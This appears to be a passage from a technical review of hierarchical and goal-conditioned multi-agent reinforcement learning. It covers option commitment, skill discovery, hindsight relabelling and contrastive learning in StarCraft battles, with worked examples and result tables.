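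Longer commitments might still help a team by making each agent's surroundings steadier. Suppose a robot explores with probability 0.1 each time it makes a choice. A flat robot, which chooses at every step, has only a 21 per cent chance of going 15 steps without exploring. A robot that chooses one goal for all 15 steps, and has a reliable low-level policy, has a 90 per cent chance, so its partner sees the usual behaviour throughout much more often. But when the hierarchical robot does explore, it may spend all 15 steps on an unusual goal. Both robots explore 10 per cent of the time on average, but the hierarchical robot's exploration is concentrated in fewer 15-step periods.

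Fixed skills could also make the environment more stable, because once the low-level policies stop changing, a teammate's behavior can change only through its choice of goals. This benefit would be smaller while the low-level policies were still learning, as they were in the trash room.

The trash-collection, basketball, box-pushing and taxi experiments do not isolate this steadying effect, because each either changed something else along with the length of commitment or did not vary commitment separately. Han and colleagues' taxi experiment comes closest, but its taxis communicated their goals to one another, which independent learners do not do.

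A direct test could extend Nachum and colleagues' first experiment to two robots with the same fixed skills. Only the time one robot commits to each skill while exploring would vary, from one step to 15. If its partner learned faster as the commitments grew longer, while both robots found rewards equally often, that would be evidence that steadier behaviour helps a teammate learn.

### What commitment costs

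Commitment can also reduce an agent's final performance. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a typical trade-off for hierarchical agents, which learn from less data. A fixed door-opening skill, for example, may save a robot a great deal of learning but fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push.

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives an example in which every goal is reachable and the low-level policy is perfect, yet the hierarchy is still suboptimal. A robot starts one square from the bottom-right corner of a grid and must reach the top-left corner. An obstacle fills the middle, so the robot must go around it, which takes 12 steps on the left or 14 on the right. The high-level policy can choose only destinations exactly five steps away.

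When the robot enters the bottom-left corner, it has a 50 per cent chance of jumping two squares up the corridor. When it enters the bottom-right corner, it has a 50 per cent chance of jumping to the top-right corner, which is five steps from the finish.

A robot that must complete every goal gains nothing from either jump. On the right, its first destination is halfway up the corridor, so if it jumps to the top, it has to walk back down. On the left, it overshoots its first destination by one square and has to step back. The right route still takes 14 steps and the left route 12, so the best it can do is go left.

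A robot that can choose again at every step should go right. It enters the corner in one step and, if it jumps, finishes in five more. If it doesn't jump, it tries again by stepping out and back in, which takes two steps. It fails once on average, so the expected total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. This is also the best result for a flat policy.

Liu and Jing then swap the two ways of acting:

| High-level policy | Must finish each goal | Can choose again at every step |
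|---|---|---|
| Best if it must finish each goal | 12 steps | 11 steps |
| Best if it can choose again at every step | 14 steps | 8 steps |

Full commitment takes four more steps than the best flat policy. Letting the already trained robot choose again saves one of those steps, because it still goes left but can use the jump there. Saving the other three requires training the high-level policy for a robot that can choose again.

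Earlier work had found that some of the loss is recoverable. Sutton, Precup and Singh showed in 1999 that an agent could do better than planned by interrupting its options before they finish, and Dietterich improved policies learned with MAXQ by executing them without the hierarchy. Liu and Jing distinguish between changing how a policy runs and changing what it learns to do. They prove that if a two-level hierarchy's high-level policy is optimal for full commitment, letting it choose again at every step never lowers its expected return. The proof assumes a Markov environment, in which the current state determines the odds of what happens next, and that assumption fails for an independent learner whose teammate is still learning.

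In their experiments, the gains were often largest where random events were common. One test used eight options in a four-room grid, where each move had a one-in-three chance of sending the agent to a random square. Agents that finished every option took 131 steps on average. The same agents took 105 steps when they could choose again at every step, and agents trained to do so took 69. In an ant navigation task with random events, choosing again raised the success rate from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with a rise from 92 to 94 per cent in the ordinary version.

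However, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse. The best results in the four-room grid mostly came from agents that committed to their options while collecting experience but learned values for a policy that could choose again. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that long stretches mainly help exploration. The same approach might also suit a team, because a teammate that takes the can a robot was heading for creates a similar surprise.

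### When a hierarchy can be nearly optimal

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives conditions that limit how much performance a single agent can lose by using a hierarchy. It divides the environment into blocks, such as rooms, and uses a simplified model in which each high-level action moves the agent from one block to another.

First, for every high-level action, the agent must have an option that matches the model's predicted reward to within an error α, and its predicted chance and speed of reaching each neighbouring block to within an error β. These limits must hold from every square where the agent might enter. Suppose that a room's exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 at the exit is worth 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second. A single prediction for "go to the exit" can't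 be accurate for both entrances if the agent can arrive at either from the same neighbouring room.

The model must also be optimistic, which means that it never rates a block's prospects below what the agent could really achieve. If both conditions hold, the best plan in the model gives a real policy whose loss is at most

[α(1 − γ̄) + βN] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)]

where N is the number of blocks, γ is the ordinary discount factor and γ̄ is the one in the simplified model.

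The formula guarantees a small loss only when β is very small. With three blocks, a γ of 0.95, rewards between 0 and 1, and no error in the promised rewards, the highest possible value is 20. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, β must be below about 0.0008, even with the most favourable γ̄. On the same scale as β, a move that is certain to reach the next block in one step scores 0.0475. A hierarchy with larger errors may still work well, but this formula would not guarantee it.

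Cipollone and colleagues also prove that the model can shorten the agent's effective planning horizon only if the agent changes blocks slowly and rewards are sparse. The trash room has sparse rewards, and a robot usually needs several steps to reach a can or bin, so a hierarchy could help there.

Their algorithm learns one option at a time, and the experience it needs grows with the number of options. With N blocks and K high-level actions, there may be up to N²K options, or 1,600 for 20 rooms and four actions. If the rooms come in only two layouts, the agent can reuse what it learns and needs at most 160. The analysis assumes that a learned option keeps working. In a team, an option for crossing a doorway might stop working when a teammate starts using the same doorway.

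## Skill discovery: learning the goals instead of writing them

The hand-written goals in the 2018 trash-collection tasks included a large part of the solution, namely that cans and bins mattered. Designers can supply far more. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (Zheng and Yu, 2024) describes a task in which three agents must get through a door that stays open only while agents hold down two of four buttons. The designers wrote out whole solutions in advance, in which two agents press buttons so that the third can pass, and the third then presses a button on the far side so that another can follow. The agents still had to learn which solution to use, who should do what, and how to reach the buttons.

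Skill discovery tries to do without hand-written goals. A skill is like an option, but it starts as a meaningless number that training has to link to useful behaviour. Subgoal methods such as MASER and LAGMA instead pick target states from the team's past experience.

### Skills that a classifier can recognise

*Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery* (Yang, Borovikov and Zha, 2019) introduces HSD, a two-level method, and uses it to train teams of three in a simulated ball sport against three scripted opponents. Every ten steps, a high-level policy picks one of four skills for each player. A low-level policy then chooses primitive actions, such as moving, passing and shooting, based on the player's observation and skill number. HSD trains the high level with QMIX and the low level with independent deep Q-learning, though the players share their networks.

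A classifier looks at what a player did during the ten steps and estimates which skill the player was using. The low-level reward combines the team's reward with the classifier's success:

R_L(z, τ) = α Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, **a**ₜ) + (1 − α) p(z | τ)

Here z is the skill, τ is the player's trajectory over the ten steps, and p(z | τ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill. That probability is about 0.25 if all four skills look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. The weight α never falls below 0.6. At that value, making the skills distinct can raise the intrinsic part of the reward from 0.1 to at most 0.4, while a goal contributes 0.6.

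At the start α is 1, so the classifier has no influence, and α falls by 0.01 only when the team wins more than 70 per cent of its evaluation matches. Players therefore learn to play from the team's reward first and become distinct later. That order suits this sport because the reward is not sparse. The team receives 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, but also 0.1 for winning the ball, −0.1 for losing it, and a tiny amount at each step for having or lacking possession. In the trash room, a team that never delivered a can would never pass the threshold, so the classifier's reward would never take effect.

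The comparison used five training runs for each method, with 100 test matches per run. Some matches ended in a draw.

| Teammates in the test | HSD: wins, losses | QMIX: wins, losses | Independent Q-learning: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those from training | 46%, 39% | 55%, 23% | 36%, 46% |
| One replaced by a scripted player | 49%, 45% | 48%, 44% | 32%, 54% |
| Two replaced by scripted players | 52%, 45% | 45%, 51% | 37%, 58% |

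HSD learned faster than both flat methods, though Yang and colleagues consider the differences between the three final win rates to be within the margin of error. But QMIX lost far fewer matches than HSD when each played with its usual teammates. HSD's clearest advantage over QMIX came with two unfamiliar teammates, possibly because HSD's players had learned their low-level policies independently.

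The skills became different from one another. One took the most shots, another scored the most goals, a third defended and stole the ball, and the fourth mainly moved up the field. In one match, one player stayed back in defence while the other two attacked.

Two variants are relevant to the objection to hand-written goals. In one, the designers replaced discovery with two hand-written rewards, 1 for scoring and 1 for stealing the ball. This team beat all the others, so discovery did not fully replace the designers' knowledge. In the other, the team learned its skills from the classifier alone, without the team reward, and did worst.

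### Distinct skills can still be useless

The trash room illustrates why the result was poor without the team's reward. Four skills that walked in four different directions would earn the full classifier reward without ever moving a can, because nothing in p(z | τ) favours skills that matter to the task.

With a truly sparse reward, though, a method has little else to learn from at first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*, took on this case with a method called HMASD, which pays for distinct behaviour from the start. It gives the whole team a skill Z and each agent its own skill z, with a classifier for each kind. Agent i's low-level reward is

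rᵢ = λₑ r + λ_D log q_D(Z | s) + λ_d log q_d(zᵢ | oᵢ, Z)

where r is the team's reward, s is the state, oᵢ is the agent's observation, q_D and q_d are the two classifiers' probabilities, and the three λs are fixed weights.

In a small test, two agents on an 8 × 8 grid had to collect a red and a blue diamond. An agent could pick up a diamond only while its partner stood on the button of the same colour, and the team received no reward until it had both diamonds. HMASD learned skills close to the goals a designer would have written: one team skill for each diamond, and four individual skills for reaching the two diamonds and the two buttons.

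The grid was small, and the number of skills happened to match the number of important places. On the much larger maps of StarCraft, most of the skills explored areas with no enemies and didn't help the team, but the method still won battles with the few that were useful. Removing the intrinsic rewards made it fail in most of the test scenarios, and removing the team's reward from the low level also hurt its performance badly.

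Skills can also collapse, when several turn into the same behaviour or the high level uses only one. A classifier discourages identical behaviour because it can't tell identical skills apart, but it doesn't stop two agents from choosing the same skill at the same time. In HSD, each agent chooses from its own observation, so agents that see similar things may duplicate each other. HMASD avoids this by assigning skills in sequence, with each choice depending on the ones before it. However, this requires a central policy that sees every agent's observation each time it assigns skills, even after training.

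Another limitation of HSD is that its classifier receives only the player's own trajectory, with information about other players removed, so it can't recognise a skill such as moving into space for a particular teammate. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more broadly that standard skill discovery ignores the partner's influence, and proposes learning skills from patterns that the partner's behaviour helps to shape.

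### Options from a map of states

Another family of methods needs neither a classifier nor a task reward. These methods start from a graph whose nodes are states and whose lines join states that are one step apart. The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − A, where A records which states are joined and D records how many neighbours each state has. An eigenvector e of L satisfies Le = λe for some number λ, and it assigns one value to every state.

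The most useful eigenvectors are those with the smallest λ above zero, because their values change slowly between neighbours and put distant states at opposite extremes. For a corridor of four squares, the first of them is

e = (−1, −0.41, 0.41, 1)

An option's intrinsic reward for moving from s to s′ is then e(s′) − e(s). Walking the corridor from left to right gives rewards of 0.59, 0.83 and 0.59 for the three steps. Reversing the sign of the reward function produces a second option that walks back. A single robot with these two options can cross the corridor in one decision, which helps it explore.

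Options that each agent discovers alone may be less useful to a team. *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2023) shows why with two agents that must both move at every step. The first has two squares, numbered 1 and 2, and the second has the four-square corridor. Each step switches both agents' square numbers between odd and even, so the sum of the two numbers either stays odd or stays even. A pair that starts at (1, 1) can therefore never reach (1, 2).

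Individual discovery gives the first agent an option between squares 1 and 2, and the second an option between squares 1 and 4. Even if each option counts as a single move, the sum stays odd or even as before, and half of the eight joint states remain out of reach. An option defined for the pair, such as one from (1, 2) to (1, 1), connects the two halves. The example shows that good exploration by each agent doesn't guarantee good exploration by the team, although it is artificial, since either agent could solve the problem by waiting for one step.

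With n agents and m states per agent, the joint graph has mⁿ nodes, so computing its eigenvectors quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. The Kronecker method approximates a joint eigenvector by multiplying the agents' individual ones. It then splits each joint goal into one destination per agent and trains each agent to reach its own.

The agents therefore choose together, but each travels separately. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (Steleac, Sridharan and Abel, 2025) plotted these eigenvectors for one agent and found that the pattern did not change at all as its teammates moved. Eigenvectors of the raw joint states changed only slightly with the teammates' positions. In both cases, the first few options mostly drove agents to the edges of the grid, where the most distant states are.

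### Options for coming together

Steleac and colleagues keep the Laplacian but change what counts as a state. They describe a team by how far apart its members are instead of by where they are. The reference point is the Fermat state, the single-agent state with the smallest total distance to all the agents:

d(s₁, …, sₙ) = min over s of Σ d(sᵢ, s)

Suppose three robots stand at (column, row) positions (1, 4), (1, 7) and (7, 5). Their Fermat state is (1, 5). Their distances to it add up to 6 across the columns and 3 across the rows, so the pair (6, 3) replaces six coordinates. If the whole team moves two squares to the right, the pair stays the same.

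This is a drastic compression. Four agents on a 15 × 15 grid have about 2.56 billion combinations of positions if they may share squares. Their total spread along each axis is a whole number from 0 to 28, so there are at most 841 pairs of spreads.

The real method trains neural networks to approximate the distance between two states, measured by how long an agent takes to get from one to the other. It keeps a separate distance for each feature, such as column, row or the item an agent is carrying, because a single total would hide which feature the agents differ in. These distances can also collapse if the network outputs the same number for every feature. A penalty discourages this by limiting how much each distance reveals about the other features.

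On the compressed graph, the extremes are states where the agents line up or meet, rather than the walls of the room. In an empty grid, one option from the first eigenvector lines up all the agents along one axis, and its reverse lines them up along the other. An option from the next eigenvector brings them together on both axes. The meeting place depends on where the agents are, so each agent has to respond to its teammates while the option is running.

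A joint option starts only if every agent chooses it at the same step, and it ends when all of them choose to stop or after 50 steps. Starting one is therefore itself a coordination problem. If four agents chose at random among six primitive actions and 20 options, they would all pick the same option about once in 23,000 steps. But a failed attempt brings no penalty like the −30 in the climbing game, so agents have little reason to stop choosing an option after a few failures.

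### Foraging and cooking with joint options

The first test domain was Level-Based Foraging on a 15 × 15 grid, with four agents and three or five apples. All four agents had to work together to load each apple. None of the nine algorithms in the earlier benchmark learned anything on this kind of task. The second domain was *Overcooked*, with one kitchen where agents must pass items to each other and another where they must work around a central counter.

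Before any training on the task, the researchers collected 500,000 transitions from teams acting at random. They used these to learn the distances and the eigenvectors, which gave 20 options for foraging and 40 for cooking. They then trained the option policies for a million steps, which they estimated was 5 to 10 per cent of the training time for the task. If each option had its own million steps, the 20 foraging options together would have taken as many steps as training on the task.

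Independent Q-learners did better with these options than without them in all four scenarios, averaged over ten runs. With the options, they also beat independent PPO and VDN, except in the kitchen that requires passing items, where VDN did better. In foraging, they beat MAPPO as well. Options from the Kronecker method and from raw joint states were less useful, and in foraging they sometimes made the learners perform worse.

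Keeping a separate distance for each feature made no difference in foraging, where an agent's state is a column and a row, but it helped in *Overcooked*. Two options in foraging and about ten in *Overcooked* were enough for most of the gain. Larger sets sometimes helped a little more, but they could also make training unstable.

These results are the best evidence here that discovered options can help independent Q-learners coordinate, but the learners also had the help of shared observations and a synchronisation rule that checked their votes. The baselines had the same observations, so those alone can't explain the gain.

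The designers also supplied the idea that lining up is useful. That suits a task in which four agents must gather around one apple, and it would suit two robots that should use the same bin, but it is less obviously useful when the robots should go to different cans. The researchers also removed the vertical coordinate by hand in kitchens where a wall separates the agents, because the distance estimates became unreliable there.

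Data collected by acting at random can also limit skill discovery. A robot will sometimes pick up a can by chance, so the data would show that carrying is possible. But the data would contain very few deliveries, and a discovery method can't map states that rarely appear in it.

### Borrowing skills from trained teams

Data from trained teams can include useful behaviour that random actions miss. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2024), in *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, extracted five-step skills from recordings of StarCraft teams already trained with MAPPO. A learned function grouped units that were acting together, so a skill could involve one unit, a few or the whole team.

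New teams then learned to choose among these skills in larger battles, where the only reward was 20 for eliminating every enemy. Teams with the recorded skills did win, but MAPPO and QMIX never won without them. HMASD never won either, although it had discovered useful skills in smaller battles.

The skills worked best when they included teamwork. In battles with ordinary rewards, skills extracted for single units did worse than joint skills, especially in battles that were not in the recordings. But letting each unit choose its own part of a joint skill worked better than making the group use the original combination.

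This approach requires recordings of competent play instead of a list of goals. Someone still has to train a team that can fight, and training one with only a reward for winning is the original problem. The recorded teams most likely learned from StarCraft's usual frequent rewards.

Language models are another possible source of goals. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (Hill, 2025) proposes using them to break a task such as robot football into subgoals, because random exploration will almost never produce a complete passing move. The paper does not test this approach. If it works, the knowledge would still come from outside the team's own experience, as with hand-written goals.

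### Learning options from failed attempts

Learning options while learning the task is hard even for one agent. In *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Romio, Melchiades and colleagues (2026) studied a single simulated robot arm. They started with Multi-updates Option Critic (MOC), which learns the options' policies, their stopping rules and the choice among them at the same time. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step unless it, or the object it had to move, was within 5 centimetres of the target.

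On the simplest task, moving the gripper to a point, MOC's success rate was zero whether it had two, four or eight options. Hindsight experience replay raised this to 100 per cent. After a failed attempt, the algorithm picks a place the gripper did reach and recalculates the rewards as if that had been the target, so the attempt becomes a successful example.

The same trick did little when the arm had to move a box. If the gripper never touches the box, the only place the box has "reached" is where it started, and there is nothing useful to relabel. Romio and colleagues therefore added a second kind of hindsight, which treats a place the gripper reached as though the box had been there. They also changed the reward to

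r = (1 − C) r_goal + C r_object

where r_goal depends on whether the box is at the target, r_object on whether the gripper is at the box, and C sets the balance. With four options, the final success rates were:

| Task | MOC | With ordinary hindsight | With both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Push a box | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Slide a box | 35% | 24% | 76% |
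| Pick up and place a box | 7% | 13% | 42% |

The improvement on the box tasks depends on a hint from the designers, who knew that the gripper had to reach the box first. This is the same kind of help as a full list of goals, though there is less of it.

The options also came close to collapsing into one. On the box tasks, the successful agents used the most-used of their four options 54 to 83 per cent of the time and the least-used 2 to 8 per cent. At 83 per cent, an agent behaved much like a flat learner with one policy. Agents trained with a similar method used their options more evenly but succeeded less often, so balanced use is not a good measure of whether options help.

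Romio and colleagues point out that ordinary hindsight works on object tasks for learners without options. Learning several policies at once, and when to use each, apparently made the problem harder. In a team, relabelled attempts would go out of date as the partner learned, as other replayed experience does.

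## StarCraft with a reward only for winning: independent learners without a hierarchy

Relabelling failed attempts can also help a team learn without options. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams to fight StarCraft battles with a reward only for winning. Their agents chose one primitive action at a time, yet they learned to win on all five maps in the main test, while independent PPO did not win on any of them. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that independent learners need a hierarchy when rewards are sparse.

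The battles take place in SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft combat. Each agent controls one unit, sees only the units near it, and can move in four directions, stop or attack a particular enemy. The enemies follow a script and attack the nearest unit they can see. A win may take 50 to 100 steps.

### Learning from outcomes instead of rewards

The method, independent contrastive reinforcement learning (ICRL), gives the team a goal instead of a reward. In StarCraft, the goal is to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. Each agent has a critic that scores how likely the team is to reach a given goal if the agent takes a given action.

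The critic consists of two networks. One, φ, converts the agent's observation and action into a list of numbers, and the other, ψ, converts a goal into a list of the same length. The score is higher when the lists are closer together:

f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

To train the critic, the algorithm draws a batch of past actions and pairs each with a total enemy health that the team actually reached later in the same battle. The critic then has to pick out each action's true outcome from all the outcomes in the batch. The loss for example i is

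Lᵢ = −log [ exp f(oᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(oᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

where j runs over the whole batch. A second term does the reverse and matches each outcome to its action. The learning is "contrastive" because it compares true outcomes with unrelated ones. The algorithm draws sooner outcomes more often. With a discount factor of 0.99, an outcome 60 steps away is about 60 per cent as likely to be drawn as one ten steps away.

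The policy learns to choose actions with high scores. In battle its goal is always a total enemy health of zero, but in training it also learns from goals set to the totals the team reached. This is hindsight relabelling, as in the robot-arm experiments. A lost battle that left the enemies with a total health of 1.5 becomes a successful example of how to reach 1.5.

Suppose that three marines face three others, and that each enemy counts as 1 at full health. In three lost battles, an agent saw the same situation and acted differently:

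| Action | Total enemy health later | Reward for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 3.0 | 0 |
| Attack an unhurt enemy | 2.4 | 0 |
| Attack the enemy that a teammate is attacking | 1.5 | 0 |

A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero learns nothing from these battles, but the contrastive critic does learn from them. If all its encodings start out the same, it gives each outcome a probability of 1/3, and the average loss is log 3, or 1.10. Suppose training then moves the three outcomes to positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and moves each action to the position of its own outcome. The critic now gives the retreat's true outcome a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.87. The true outcomes of the other two actions get 0.79 and 0.87, and the average loss falls to 0.18.

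The agent has to choose an action for a goal of zero, which the team has never reached. If the goal network continues the pattern and places zero at position 7, the three actions are 7, 5 and 3 away from it, so the joint attack scores highest. The network may not continue the pattern, because it has not trained on a total of zero. But the critic has learned to tell the three actions apart, which it could not have learned from the reward.

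### Results on five maps

Nimonkar and colleagues trained each method five times for 50 million steps, and gave the PPO methods a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The table shows the highest average win rate that each method reached during training:

| Battle | ICRL | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines against three | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| Eight marines against eight | 84% | 0% | 0% |
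| Two stalkers and three zealots on each side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Six hydralisks against eight zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three stalkers against five zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO's results on the first map varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Two runs that won 90 per cent of battles and three that never won would produce exactly the reported average and standard deviation. If that is what happened, MAPPO could learn the battle once it had won a few times, but it often didn't get those first wins.

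MAPPO's win rates of zero on the other maps also show that centralised training did not make up for the missing reward. More random exploration did not make up for it either. On the map with stalkers and zealots, Nimonkar and colleagues tried adding noise to MAPPO's actions, adding noise to its network's parameters, and rewarding it for less predictable behaviour, but none of these versions won a battle.

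ICRL's advantage was smaller when unit types and starting positions varied from battle to battle. With five units a side, MAPPO learned more slowly than ICRL but ended with a better average. With ten, ICRL did better. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the random starts made the reward-based methods explore more widely.

### Two methods that take subgoals from past experience

Nimonkar and colleagues also compared ICRL with MASER and LAGMA, two methods designed for sparse rewards. On the map with stalkers and zealots, ICRL won about 60 per cent of battles after 5 million steps, while the other two stayed near zero. In a separate test on the same map, ICRL won only 33 per cent after 5 million steps, but 82 per cent by 8 million.

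Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *MASER*, built their method on QMIX. For each agent, it searches a stored episode for the observation with the highest value of

½ max Qᵢ + ½ Q_tot / N

where Qᵢ is the agent's own estimate, Q_tot is the team's and N is the number of agents. That observation becomes the agent's subgoal. Suppose an episode has three moments at which the first quantity, max Qᵢ, is 2, 6 and 4, and the second, Q_tot/N, is 3, 3 and 7. The averages are 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so MASER chooses the third moment. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward that rises as it gets closer to the subgoal. MASER measures closeness with a learned encoding, which places two observations near each other if they give the available actions similar relative values.

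If the team has never received a reward, the chosen moment is arbitrary. Papadopoulos and colleagues blamed this weakness for MASER's failures in foraging and warehouse tasks. But when they tested four agents opening doors with pressure plates, MASER had the best average of eleven algorithms, though with six agents it fell far behind the leaders.

Na and Moon (2024), in *LAGMA*, start from the team's whole state. A network sorts states into a limited number of groups, and the algorithm tracks the average return that followed each group. It also stores the sequences of groups that led to the highest returns. When the team moves into a new group on one of these sequences, it receives a bonus of

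γ × max(C − max Q, 0)

where C is the average return recorded for that group and max Q is the team's current estimate. If C is 5, the estimate is 3 and γ is 0.99, the bonus is 1.98. This raises the estimate towards the returns that the team has really earned. But if the team has never won and only wins pay, C is zero for every group. The bonus then disappears, except where an estimate happens to be below zero. LAGMA can therefore help a team repeat a success, but it offers little help in finding the first one.

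Neither method was designed for a reward this rare. In the "sparse" version of StarCraft that Jeon and colleagues used, a team received 200 points for a win and 10 for each enemy killed, and lost 5 for each teammate killed. The team was therefore rewarded for killing the first of five enemies, long before it could win. Na and Moon used the same rewards, and both methods did well with them. Their failure under a win-only reward shows how much they relied on the points for kills.

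It is also weak evidence against temporal abstraction, because agents trained with MASER or LAGMA still choose primitive actions, and the subgoals only change their rewards. Neither method has the kind of high-level policy the trash-collecting robots had, which picks a goal and commits to it for many steps.

### Behaviour before the first win

Nimonkar and colleagues watched how one team's behaviour changed during training on the map with stalkers and zealots. At first the units fled to the edge of the map, where the enemy killed them. Later they stood still and shot at the approaching enemies. By 2 million steps they had tried several strategies but had not yet won. At 4 million steps they were concentrating their fire and "kiting", or retreating between shots to keep the enemy from getting close. By 8 million steps, stalkers attacked from a distance while zealots fought at close range,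 although all the units shared one policy network. The units trained with independent PPO kept behaving more or less at random.

The agents may have won some games before they developed the later skills. In the separate test on this map, the average win rate was 8 per cent after 1 million steps and 18 per cent after 4 million, so some runs won early. The change from fleeing to standing and shooting is the clearest evidence of learning before a win.

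Similar behaviour had appeared in single-agent tasks. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one difficult goal in each of three tasks, such as a peg inside a hole, and no rewards. Acting at random, the arm never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any task. With contrastive learning, it first succeeded after about 3,200 to 15,900 episodes on average, depending on the task. It learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. An arm that also practised on easier goals chosen by people did considerably worse, so adding such goals does not always help.

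Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. At the start of training, the encodings of all states are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. To match actions with outcomes, the critic has to tell the visited states apart. Training removes what their encodings all share with the goal, because it doesn't help distinguish them. States on unsuccessful paths then resemble the goal less. Because the agent seeks states that resemble the goal, it moves on to places where training has not yet reduced the resemblance.

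For example, suppose two rooms both start with a similarity to the goal of 0.9. After many visits to the first room without finding the goal, its similarity falls to 0.2, while the second room's is still close to 0.9, so the agent goes to the second room next. If it finds the goal there, the goal becomes a true outcome of the states along that path, so their similarity rises and the agent returns. Optimistic initial Q-values had a similar effect in the four-room experiments.

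Bastankhah and colleagues tested this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, storing one vector per state instead of using a neural network. The vectors for the most visited states became less similar to the goal's vector before the first success and more similar to it afterwards. When they replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. They also gave one patch of floor in a four-room maze the same encoding as the goal. The agent often detoured to that patch, even in episodes when it went on to reach the real goal.

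All these agents worked alone, and Nimonkar and colleagues only suspect that the same process operates in a team. Their StarCraft goal also makes the search easier. Total enemy health starts at its maximum, so the outcomes a team has not yet reached are all lower totals, and a team that seeks unfamiliar outcomes will also make progress towards winning.

### How much information the goal supplies

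This is a problem for the comparison with PPO. A win-only reward gives the same zero to a team that nearly won and a team that never fired a shot, whereas relabelled health totals distinguish them. The PPO agents could see enemy health in their observations, but nothing in their training indicated that it mattered.

Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether the method depends on singling out enemy health. They replaced total enemy health with the team's full observations. The goal became an example of these observations in which every enemy had zero health and everything else came from an arbitrary earlier moment. ICRL did even better on the map with stalkers and zealots, which shows that the designers did not have to choose which numbers to give the critic. But the observations still included partial progress, because they recorded each loss of enemy health, and someone still had to supply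 the example of a win.

In the follow-up, *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) tried three descriptions of the StarCraft goal: total enemy health, the health of each enemy, and the share of visible enemies still alive. The choice of goal affected results much less than the choice of reward affected independent PPO. However, even the coarsest of these goals can change when a single enemy dies.

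A harder test would use a goal with only two values, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Every relabelled outcome before the first win would be 0. In the three-marine example, the critic would choose among three identical outcomes, so it could be right no more than one time in three, and its loss would stay at 1.10. Until the first win, ICRL would have no more to learn from than PPO. Neither Nimonkar and colleagues nor Osman and colleagues report such a test.

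Information about partial progress was not enough by itself, though. On the map with stalkers and zealots, Nimonkar and colleagues compared ICRL with four other ways of learning from relabelled outcomes:

| Method | Win rate after 4 million steps | After 8 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL | 18% | 82% |
| Imitating the actions that led to each outcome | 33% | 38% |
| Contrastive learning with one network instead of two | 5% | 31% |
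| A related classifier that learns from its own later estimates | 1% | 16% |
| Ordinary hindsight replay | 0% | 0% |

Imitation was ahead after 4 million steps but improved little afterwards. The version with one network differed from ICRL only in its critic, so encoding actions and goals separately seems to account for much of the final advantage. The method also depends on giving its critic the policy's probabilities for all the actions. When Nimonkar and colleagues gave it only the action taken, the team never won.

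Osman and colleagues gave independent PPO the information it lacks under a win-only reward. Half the available reward came from winning and half from damage dealt minus damage received. Over ten runs of each method on each of six StarCraft maps, independent PPO did about as well as their new contrastive method, which combines a critic like ICRL's with PPO's way of updating the policy. The new method beat ICRL, with a combined score of 0.96 against 0.84. Independent PPO can therefore learn these battles, and its zeros under a win-only reward are better explained by the lack of feedback than by a general inability to coordinate.

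### How independent the agents are

ICRL's agents are not strictly independent. They share their networks, and the critic's goals come from the whole team's observations. Sharing networks can't explain ICRL's advantage over independent PPO, whose agents also shared a network. The team-wide goals might explain some of it, although Nimonkar and colleagues say that goals based on each agent's own observations would not do much worse. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

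A test with simulated robots shows more directly that splitting up control need not hurt. In one version, a separate agent controlled each limb. In the other, a single agent trained with contrastive learning controlled the whole body. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent within half a metre of its target:

| Robot | One agent per limb | One agent for the whole body | Independent PPO |
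|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 271 | 235 | 7 |
| Half-cheetah | 902 | 903 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The difference for the ant is about as large as the variation between runs, and both versions nearly always failed with the humanoid. But the separate agents did at least as well as the single agent except with the half-cheetah, where they did negligibly worse. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that each agent has a simpler problem because it searches only for ways to move its own limb.

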